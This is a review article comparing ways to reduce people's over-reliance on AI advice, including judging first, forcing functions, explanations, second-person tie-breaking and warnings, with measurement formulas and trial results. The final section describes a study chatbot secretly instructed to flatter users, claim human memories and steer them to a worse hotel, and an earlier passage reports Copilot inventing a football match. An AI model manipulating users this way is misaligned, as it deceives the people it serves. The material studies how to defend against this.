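# Reducing over-reliance on AI advice: adversarial questioning, alternative scenarios and cognitive forcing functions compared

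## How people over-rely on AI advice and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when the advice is wrong. Psychologists encountered the problem in aviation in the early 1990s, when pilots made mistakes by following automated checklists, and researchers have since found it in hospitals and online experiments. It matters most when an organisation leaves the final decision to a person, hoping they will catch the system's errors. Researchers have proposed many procedures to help people catch these errors. Whether a procedure works depends on how over-reliance is measured, which is harder than it looks.

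When radiologists search brain scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery wall that can burst, an AI may mistakenly mark a harmless variant, such as an artery that splits for a short stretch and rejoins. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes an experiment with such false alarms. Nine readers rated 20 scans twice, once in the conventional way and once with the AI's markings. The least experienced readers correctly called the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group made only 30 readings, and a reader who suspects an aneurysm has not necessarily made a wrong diagnosis.

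A reader who sees an aneurysm on a scan because the AI falsely marked one has over-relied. *Under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice, as when the AI marks a real aneurysm on the next scan and the same reader, now annoyed with the software, dismisses the mark. *Appropriate reliance* means rejecting the first mark and following the second. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adopts a definition that requires a person to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Switching the AI off therefore prevents over-reliance but does not count as appropriate reliance.

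*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence. It covers errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. It is wider than over-reliance in that it includes errors made without any advice to follow, as when someone reading a scan overlooks an aneurysm that the AI left unmarked. It is also narrower in one respect. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that it makes sense to call someone biased only if evidence against the output was available to them. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction therefore shows automation bias if his instruments contradict it, but not if he has no evidence against it.

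The effect can be large. In a 1992 flight simulation that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, while 25% made that error with a traditional checklist. Experience does not always protect people as it did in the aneurysm study. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists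 saw a suggestion in all of these readings, so part of the gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave.

### Why people accept wrong advice

The oldest explanation for over-reliance is that people take mental shortcuts. They tend to put as little thought into a decision as they can, and accepting an automated output takes less effort than examining the evidence. On this view, people stop searching once they have an answer, even if they do not believe the machine is especially clever.

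In October 2025 West Midlands Police wrote a report for a local safety committee in Birmingham, which had advised that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for a match there. The report said the club's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that an interviewee told the chief inspector of constabulary the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Checking a fixture list would have exposed it. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that the force had not done "even basic due diligence". However, the error's effect is harder to isolate than it would be in an experiment. The safety committee had settled on its advice eight days before it received this report, so the invented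 match cannot explain the original decision, though some other AI-generated claims had reached the committee earlier, in a letter. Both inquiries also found confirmation bias: the officers already believed the fans were dangerous and did little to question false information that fitted this view.

A second account explains over-reliance mainly by trust. People think the system is more capable than it is, so they defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias when people defer despite contrary evidence in plain view, and weak automation bias when they never look at that evidence. They discuss earlier experiments by Linda Skitka and her colleagues, which suggest that the two accounts apply under different conditions. When all the relevant data were easy to access, people's belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they followed wrong recommendations.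 When the data took work to find, that belief mattered much less, and attention and effort mattered more.

Anchoring is another possible cause of over-reliance. Someone who sees the AI's answer first may start from it and adjust too little, however hard they think. If so, hiding the answer until they have formed their own view should help more than having them think harder with the answer on screen. The evidence on thinking harder is mixed, though. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites research in which slow, deliberate thinking did counteract anchoring on the first suggestion.

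All of these accounts treat over-reliance as some kind of failure. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that it is often a choice, and not a silly one. Checking advice costs time and effort. If the advice is usually right and a mistake costs little, a person may do better to accept it and move on. One can write the idea as an inequality, in notation that is not theirs. Let *e* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *V* the value of avoiding the error and *C* the cost of the check. Then checking pays only if

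*e* × *d* × *V* > *C*.

Nobody works this out consciously, but the account implies that over-reliance should fall when checking takes less effort or when errors have worse consequences. Both predictions can be tested.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, which fits the view that people over-rely on AI to save effort. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer, so trust may contribute too, and over-reliance may have no single cause. Bengio and colleagues also note that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

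### Why explanations did not solve the problem

For some years, explanations seemed the obvious remedy for over-reliance. The idea was that if the AI gave its reasons, a person could notice a bad one and reject the answer based on it. This idea persists in medicine, where *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) starts from the premise that such explanations can help physicians understand and verify the rationale for a diagnosis.

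In experiments, explanations have mostly failed to reduce over-reliance on AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues review studies in which people and AI were about equally accurate. Explanations in these studies seemed to make people accept more of the AI's predictions, both right and wrong, and when the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that visual or written rationales do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that users defer more to outputs that are harder to verify.

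These failures may occur because people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, or because it makes them more committed to the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest instead that the explanations saved people no work, which is more convincing for many of the tasks. In one earlier study, people answered reading-comprehension questions, and working through the AI's written argument took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, they estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed ingredients whose calories they would have had to guess and add up. If checking an answer takes as long as finding it, an explanation gives people no new reason to check.

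To test this, the researchers used mazes, which let them vary the two efforts separately. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the answer was wrong, the highlighted route ran through a wall, so participants who saw the route could find the error by following it.

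The highlighted route did not affect over-reliance in the easy mazes but lowered it in the hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, it also raised the share of hard mazes that people solved correctly. This fits the theory, because the route replaces most of the long search that a hard maze requires but saves no time in an easy maze, which takes only a moment to solve.

Another 170 people received the route in words, such as "left, up, right, up". They had the same information as those who saw the line, but they had to trace it through the maze step by step, and they over-relied as much as people with no explanation. Other versions made errors hard to miss. In one, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result is evidence against the idea that some over-reliance is inevitable.

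People also over-relied less when checking the AI's answer could earn them more. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 new participants either one cent or fifty cents for each hard maze solved correctly. Since the AI was wrong about one time in five, even a perfect check was worth only about a fifth of a cent on average at the low rate, compared with ten cents at the high rate. In a last study, participants chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and a smaller payment for a maze with an explanation as well. People seem to know roughly which explanations save them work, since participants gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

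The researchers had predicted that highlighting the route would reduce over-reliance in the medium mazes, since following a line should be easier than searching a grid of 625 squares. The estimate was in that direction, but the data could not rule out that highlighting had no effect. The researchers suggest that the mazes were not hard enough. That may be so, but the theory does not specify in advance how much effort an explanation has to save. The people who read written routes also joined the study later than those who saw highlights, so assignment was not fully random. In addition, the explanations were ideal. Outside the laboratory, an AI may highlight the part of an X-ray that most influenced its output, which does not show the doctor whether the output is right. The experiments therefore support only the claim that explanations reduce over-reliance where they make checking the AI's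 answer much easier than doing the task, which many real explanations do not do.

### How researchers measure reliance

Reliance is a behaviour, and asking people how much they trust an AI measures only their attitude. Many studies still ask, since this is the easiest method. But a person may distrust an AI and follow it because they have nothing better, or may trust it because it tends to agree with them. Raees and Papangelis therefore argue for measures based on the decisions people make.

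The usual method begins with cases whose right answers the researcher knows (decisions with no single right answer need separate treatment). The researcher sorts them by whether the AI's advice is right or wrong and works out two shares:

- over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice given
- under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice given

If the AI gives wrong advice on 40 cases and a person goes along with it in 24, her over-reliance is 60%.

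These shares count people as over-relying on the AI even if they would have made the same mistake alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, for example, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. The problem is worst with yes-or-no questions, because someone guessing at random would match wrong advice half the time. This is one reason Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four exits, which lowers the rate for pure guessing to a quarter.

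Switching measures deal with this. The person first records an answer alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. Now the researcher can set aside the cases in which person and AI agreed from the start and look at the disagreements. Raees and Papangelis describe two such measures, which the information-systems researcher Max Schemmer and his colleagues introduced in 2023:

- *relative AI reliance*: of the cases in which the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer
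- *relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer

Someone who relies appropriately scores high on both. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review record a first answer before showing people the advice. Committing to an answer first may itself change how people treat the advice, so this method of measurement is also one of the remedies being tested.

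An invented example shows why one needs several of these figures at once. A person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that is right on 60 of them and wrong on 40. Her own first answers are right on 42 of the 60 questions the AI gets right and 28 of the 40 it gets wrong, so she would get 70 right alone. She never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. An intervention then makes her warier, so she switches to the AI's answer half as often as before, whether the AI is right or wrong.

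| | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 60) | 54 | 48 |
| Right advice rejected (of 60) | 6 | 12 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 40) | 24 | 18 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 40) | 16 | 22 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 45% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 20% |
| Relative AI reliance | 12 of 18 (67%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 16 of 28 (57%) | 22 of 28 (79%) |
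| Correct final answers (of 100) | 70 | 70 |

Over-reliance has dropped by 15 percentage points, and a researcher who measured nothing else would report a success. But the person gets as many answers right as before. She now rejects six more pieces of wrong advice and six more pieces of right advice, and the gain and the loss cancel out. The switching measures show what happened: one rose and the other fell. She has become more reluctant to change her mind and no better at telling when she should. (With an AI that erred less often, the same reluctance would have lowered her score.)

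Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in a 2021 experiment, cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people think before they accept advice, reduced acceptance of correct advice as well as incorrect advice. Yet of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance.

Accuracy can't show whether over-reliance has fallen. In the example, accuracy stayed the same while over-reliance fell. Accuracy can also rise while over-reliance stays the same. If a different intervention had led the same person to accept all 60 pieces of right advice and still accept 24 of the 40 pieces of wrong advice, she would have had 76 correct answers, and her over-reliance would still have been 60%. The problem is clearest when the AI is much better than its user. Suppose the AI is right 90 times in 100 and the person alone 70 times. If she accepts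 everything without thinking, her accuracy rises by 20 points and her over-reliance is 100%. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this worry about earlier studies in which explanations improved performance. People in those studies may simply have trusted the AI more, without understanding it any better.

### The interventions

Researchers have tried three kinds of remedy. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step within the decision that interrupts quick acceptance and requires deliberate thought. In a *judge-first procedure*, for example, the person records a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. *Adversarial questioning* confronts the person with questions or objections meant to expose weaknesses in the AI's advice or in their own reasons for a decision. In *alternative-scenario generation*, someone, or the AI, produces other explanations or outcomes that fit the evidence before the person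 settles on one.

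## Making people judge before they see the AI's answer

Doctors were using cognitive forcing well before anyone applied it to AI. A doctor who misses a diagnosis often knows the disease, but she has settled on another explanation too early and interpreted later evidence to fit it. In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry described "cognitive forcing strategies" for preventing such errors. For instance, a checklist may include the dangerous causes of chest pain, so that a doctor who suspects a pulled muscle still has to consider heart problems. In a diagnostic time-out, she stops before acting on the diagnosis and asks whether it still fits the patient. A stricter procedure requires her to explicitly rule out a particular alternative.

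Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, distinguish such steps from educational strategies, which teach doctors about biases in the hope that they will remember the lesson when they see patients. According to research they cite, steps at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching does. In the medical literature, though, a "cognitive forcing strategy" can also be a mental habit that doctors learn in a seminar.

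The results in medicine are mixed. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues, found that training medical students to use such strategies did not reduce their errors on computer-based cases. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports this result alongside more encouraging ones. In one randomised trial, mental health professionals who had learnt about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes when diagnosing bipolar disorder in children from written cases. In another study, a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' diagnoses. The mental health professionals improved after training alone, which weakens one possible explanation of Sherbino's result, that students can forget to use a strategy they have learnt but not a step that the procedure requires.

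Software can withhold the AI's answer until a doctor has formed her own. These trials could not use this kind of forcing because a doctor can't hide her own first hunch from herself.

### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues knew of no earlier intervention designed specifically to reduce over-reliance on AI and shown to work. They showed online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Participants made each choice from a list of about ten, so random guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove 10% of the time and get the whole substitution right about 1% of the time.

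A simulated AI helped them and was right about the ingredient on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it failed to recognise the high-carbohydrate ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which contained little carbohydrate. The AI also listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a participant could find a mistake, such as the rice being left out, by comparing the list with the photograph.

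The researchers tested three forcing designs:

- *On demand*: the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked to see it. Earlier research had found that people sometimes resist advice they did not ask for.
- *Update*: the participant chose alone, then saw the suggestion and could change her answer. This is a judge-first procedure.
- *Wait*: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image. The researchers expected participants to form their own idea in the meantime and then test the AI's explanation against it.

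Two other designs showed the suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each replacement. One of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In a sixth condition, participants had no AI. Each person answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block. The AI was wrong on three questions per block. The analysis covers 199 people, after the researchers excluded another 49 who chose ingredients that were not on the plate for more than 55% of the questions.

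| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions** | | | |
| Right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right full substitution | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| **Questions where the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right full substitution | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced over-reliance on the AI when people chose the ingredient. When the AI was wrong, 48% of answers followed it, compared with 64% with ordinary explanations, and more than three times as many answers were right. People without any AI still did far better on the same questions. Their accuracy was 41 percentage points higher than with ordinary explanations, and forcing closed 19 points of that gap. For the full substitution, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could easily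 have arisen by chance.

Overall accuracy was practically the same with forcing as with explanations, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong. That should have raised the total by nearly five points, but the total rose by only one, so the forced participants must have done worse when the AI was right, by about five points. This is a rough inference from adjusted averages, but it agrees with how Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the experiment.

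The 2021 experiment is also weaker evidence for judging first than its reputation suggests. Its main results pool all three forcing designs, only one of which made people answer before seeing the advice. The researchers found no significant differences among the three, but they had only about 130 answers per design on the questions where the AI was wrong, so they could have missed a sizeable difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether writing down an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds.

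There is still reason to think that judging first, in particular, could help. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest treating forcing functions as a change in how much effort a decision takes. On that view, a person who judges first does most of the work of checking the advice before she sees it. Comparing the advice with her own answer then takes a second or two, so accepting it blindly no longer saves her much effort.

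### Disliked designs and need for cognition

After each block, participants rated the system on five-point scales. They found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They were also slightly less trusting of the forcing designs and less keen to use them, though neither difference was statistically significant.

Correlations provide stronger evidence that comfort and performance conflict. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted the system more and wanted to use it more did worse, while people who found the task more difficult chose the right ingredient more often. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people tend to dislike the designs that reduce over-reliance. But differences between people may explain part of the link. Someone inclined to trust any AI will probably both enjoy using it and follow its wrong advice, whatever the design.

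The researchers also asked who benefited. They worried that a remedy based on effort would mostly help people who already did well. They used four questions to measure *need for cognition*, a personality trait that reflects how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. People with a high need for cognition did perform better on the task overall, choosing the right ingredient 67% of the time, compared with 44% for the others.

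On the questions where the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of correct ingredient choices by similar amounts among people with a high need for cognition (from 8% to 29%) and those with a low one (from 9% to 26%). The groups differed on the full substitution, where the share of correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. Only the high group's gain was significant. Over-reliance on the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% in the high group and from 50% to 37% in the low group, and again only the high group's change was significant.

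Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who like thinking. This may be right, but a significant result in one half of a sample and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the two effects differ. With ordinary explanations, people with a low need for cognition followed the wrong advice less often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if over-reliance were laziness. They were no more accurate, though, because they made many more mistakes of their own.

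The high group also trusted the forcing designs less than ordinary explanations and was less willing to use them, whereas the low group rated both about the same. The researchers therefore suggest that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking might benefit from stricter forcing and still put up with it. To limit the annoyance, they also suggest forcing thought only in the small fraction of cases where it seems likely to improve the decision.

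### Judging first, tested alone

To test whether the order matters, researchers have to give two groups the same advice and vary only when they see it. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* gives a theoretical reason to expect a difference. Advice that comes first helps determine which explanations a person considers at all, while advice that comes after she has judged has to compete with explanations she has already thought of. The risk of judging first is that she becomes attached to her own answer. In an analysis of four medical studies with 330 clinicians, Campagner (2026) reports signs of both this self-anchoring and automation bias.

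In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested the effect of judging first on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. In one scenario, a pupil rarely volunteered in class but took notes, finished her work and took part in other ways. The panel judged that silence alone is poor evidence of low engagement. The misleading AI advice was to treat her silence as disengagement and call on pupils at random.

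Everyone in the two AI groups received good advice on six scenarios and misleading advice on the other six. GPT-4 drafted the advice, and Yan revised it so that the misleading advice sounded as professional as the good advice. One group answered each scenario, read the advice and answered again. The other read the advice with the scenario, answered, and then got a neutral prompt to reread the scenario and revise their answer if they wished. A third group received no AI advice.

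When the advice was misleading, the judge-first group got 54% of its final answers right, compared with 37% for the advice-first group. The judge-first group copied both parts of the misleading recommendation 26% of the time, while the advice-first group did so 47% of the time. On these scenarios, the advice-first group did significantly worse than the trainees who had no AI, but the judge-first group did not. Judging first therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm from the misleading advice, a much better result than forcing achieved in 2021.

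When the advice was good, the two groups scored 65% and 66%, but the data are also compatible with judging first causing a moderate loss of accuracy. The similar scores make sense because the advice-first group often went against good advice, getting about a third of those answers wrong with the right answer on the screen.

The advice-first group also had a separate prompt to reread the scenario, so the groups differed in more than order. This prompt probably did not create the judge-first group's advantage, because it gave the advice-first group an extra chance to notice the misleading advice. The dependence on an expert panel is a more serious limit, since a teacher who disagreed with the panel for good reasons would have counted as wrong. The trial was also not preregistered.

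Another experiment did find a drawback to judging first, according to *Judge first, then ask*, a commentary on this research. Agudo and colleagues had 150 participants judge either before or after seeing a simulated AI's advice. Those who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but they did worse than the others when it was right.

### The heart-sound trial

The least favourable result comes from a study of doctors and medical students. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call all the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Before starting, participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. Half of them saw the AI's answer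 before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave their own answer and a confidence rating, and then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs.

The AI's accuracy then fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture of the sound came from different recordings, which was a further clue that something was wrong. If judging first protects people from bad advice, the judge-first group should have pulled ahead as the AI got worse.

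In the last block, the judge-first group got 52% of the final classifications right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The judge-first doctors had not become worse at hearing murmurs, since the accuracy of their first answers did not fall significantly from block to block. They gave right answers and then changed them after seeing the AI disagree. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so it disagreed with every correct first answer, and doctors who switched to its answer got the case wrong.

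The difference between 52% and 65% is uncertain because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. Calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Schlicker and colleagues report, the 95% interval for the difference in the last block runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The researchers did find that the pattern across all four blocks differed significantly between the groups. So the trial gives good reason to doubt that judging first helped, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

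Falling confidence may explain why people gave up right answers. The judge-first doctors became less sure of their first answers over successive blocks, although those answers did not get worse, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first may have made this worse. Someone who sees the AI's answer before listening may never notice a conflict, whereas someone who has already committed to an answer notices each disagreement. These disagreements added up over the blocks, and the doctors were not told who was right.

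After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned on their own that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed. Reliability fell much faster than it would in most real failures, and everyone completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the results of the last block.

### What a first judgement can contribute

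The trainee teachers and the doctors followed almost the same procedure with opposite results. To see how this could happen, it helps to write down what advice does to someone who has already answered. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give an equation for a person's accuracy with advice, which one can rearrange to show the gain over judging alone. Let *p* be the chance that the person's first answer is right and *q* the chance that the AI is right. Let *h* be her relative AI reliance (the share of right advice she accepts after starting wrong), and *f* the share of wrong advice she accepts after starting right, which is one minus her relative self-reliance. Then

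gain = (1 − *p*) × *q* × *h* − *p* × (1 − *q*) × *f*.

The equation assumes that she never changes an answer the AI agrees with, and that her mistakes are independent of the AI's. The first product measures the benefit from errors the AI corrects, and the second measures the damage from right answers she abandons. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, *q* was zero, so the advice could only do damage, and the amount depended on *f*. Judging first can help a person in that position only if she then keeps her answer.

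It also does little for people whose first answers are poor. In one of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They were right 51% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Committing to an answer first gives such people a reason to resist advice that is much more accurate than their own judgment. The trainee teachers' first answers were better. Judging from Yan's figures, at least 46% were right on the scenarios with good advice, compared with about 6% expected from guessing.

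The meal experiment contains both situations. Most people know that rice has more carbohydrate than broccoli, and half the participants without AI chose the right ingredient on the questions that the AI got wrong. Forcing helped a good deal with that choice. Finding the best substitute, though, meant balancing carbohydrate against flavour similarity, which the researchers had calculated from a database of flavour molecules. People had less knowledge of their own to draw on for this. Without AI, they got the full substitution right 18% of the time, and forcing raised accuracy by only six points when the AI was wrong.

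Even a competent person needs some way to recognise that the advice is wrong. The photograph of the meal showed the ingredient the AI had missed, and the classroom scenarios contained evidence against the misleading plan, such as the quiet pupil's notes. In both cases a person could look again and find a reason to prefer her own answer. The doctors could replay the recording, but the AI only labelled it normal or abnormal and gave no reason they could check, so they had to weigh their own hearing against a figure of 96%. This explanation is a conjecture because the experiments differ in many other ways, but it fits the maze experiments' findings on explanations that make errors easy to see.

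Berger and colleagues separate the ability to recognise bad advice from the general willingness to take advice, using a method from signal detection theory. They compute

*d′* = z(*h*) − z(*f*) and *c* = −½ × [z(*h*) + z(*f*)],

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A *d′* of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A positive *c* means that she tends to reject advice whatever its quality. Averaged over the ten datasets, people accepted 34% of the right advice that contradicted them and 20% of the wrong advice. Those averages give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, so people were reluctant to take advice and only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to take.

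This complicates the case for judging first. A procedure that raises only *c* makes people more stubborn, like the person in the invented example, who ended up with as many right answers as before. The participants in these datasets were already stubborn, and the AI was on average more accurate than they were, so they needed a higher *d′* instead. Berger and colleagues also found no clear improvement in *d′* in the datasets where the AI explained its answers.

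### Letting someone else settle the disagreement

Their own proposal is a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI judge the case separately. If the two agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. This approach doesn't depend on teaching people to tell good advice from bad, because the first person never has to choose between her own answer and the AI's.

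Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on subjects including skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points on the pooled data. They also compared it with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations. It was more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. Those three all came from the hotel reviews, where the second person was guessing too.

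It would be a mistake to cite this as evidence for the judge-first procedure. In three of the ten datasets (rearrest, deepfakes and one of the two on skin lesions), the people receiving ordinary advice had already answered on their own before they saw it. They judged first, and the tree still did better. The advantage comes from what happens after a disagreement:

| Type of disagreement | Share of all cases | Right answer if the same person decides | Right answer if a second person decides |
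|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

When the AI was right, the second person confirmed its answer about twice as often as the first person switched to it. When the AI was wrong, the first person's reluctance to switch helped, while the second person rejected the error less than half the time. On these rounded figures, the tree gains nearly 8 points from the upper row and loses just over 4 on the lower one. For some datasets, nobody had recorded a first answer from the people who received advice, so the researchers had to infer how often they switched by comparing them with people who worked alone.

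The tree also uses more labour. It needed the second person in between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so part of its advantage may come from asking two people. Among the least accurate third of participants, a strong partner added 17 points over ordinary AI advice and an average partner about 9, but a weak partner left them slightly worse off. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest keeping senior staff for the disagreements. The researchers have not tried this, since they assembled the trees on a computer from answers that people had given alone. A consultant who knows she is settling a disagreement between a trainee and an AI might decide differently than one answering alone.

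A more basic drawback for anyone mainly worried about over-reliance is that the tree does worse when the AI is wrong. Its overall advantage comes from the 77% of cases in which the AI was right. In the rest, it was 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people working without AI. People often get the same cases wrong as the AI does, and when the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the tree accepts the answer without consulting anyone else.

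## Pauses, warnings and required reasons at the point of acceptance

People can form their own judgment first only if the software can withhold the AI's advice. This is easy when the advice is a single diagnosis, but a chatbot's suggestions are spread through a conversation, and people who ask an AI for a long report usually do so because they don't want to write it themselves. Other remedies therefore apply after the advice appears. They make the user wait, show a warning, ask a question or leave part of the AI's reasoning for the user to finish.

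A pause is the simplest of these. The person sees the advice but can't accept it for some seconds, though she can wait out the delay by looking at her phone. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite research on computer security in which designs that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. The 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested came before the advice, so it is not evidence about a pause afterwards. A pause removes the reward for haste, since the person has to wait anyway and may as well check the advice, but it gives her no guidance on where to look.

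### Warnings in the middle of a conversation

A warning can at least point to the suspicious message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings against *dark patterns*, ways of presenting things that steer people towards choices against their interests. They asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation on social media. At ten fixed points in its 28 replies, hidden instructions made the chatbot use a dark pattern, such as flattering the user, claiming to have human memories or slipping in a topic that nobody had raised. In one reply it described a hotel warmly and a nearby competitor in a single flat sentence. The favoured hotel cost more and had lower ratings on Google, which participants could look up.

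Two of the five groups had an animated dog beside the chat. A separate AI model classified each exchange, and when it detected a dark pattern, the dog barked and participants saw a message with the name of the suspected pattern and a request to reconsider. One group could dismiss the message. The other had to type a reply before continuing, though a single letter would have been enough because the reply could be any length and nobody checked its content.

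Two more groups read a briefing on dark patterns beforehand, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The last group had no help.

| Group | Steered suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning and required reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

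The plain warning was the only intervention that clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. Half of the participants without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who received plain warnings. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the warning with a required reply would work best.

The group that had to reply did not differ significantly from the group without help or from the group with plain warnings. The 95% interval for the difference between the two kinds of warning, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from about 1 point in favour of the reply to 20 points against it. With 30 people in each group, the experiment shows only that a large benefit from the reply is unlikely, not that the reply made the warning less effective.

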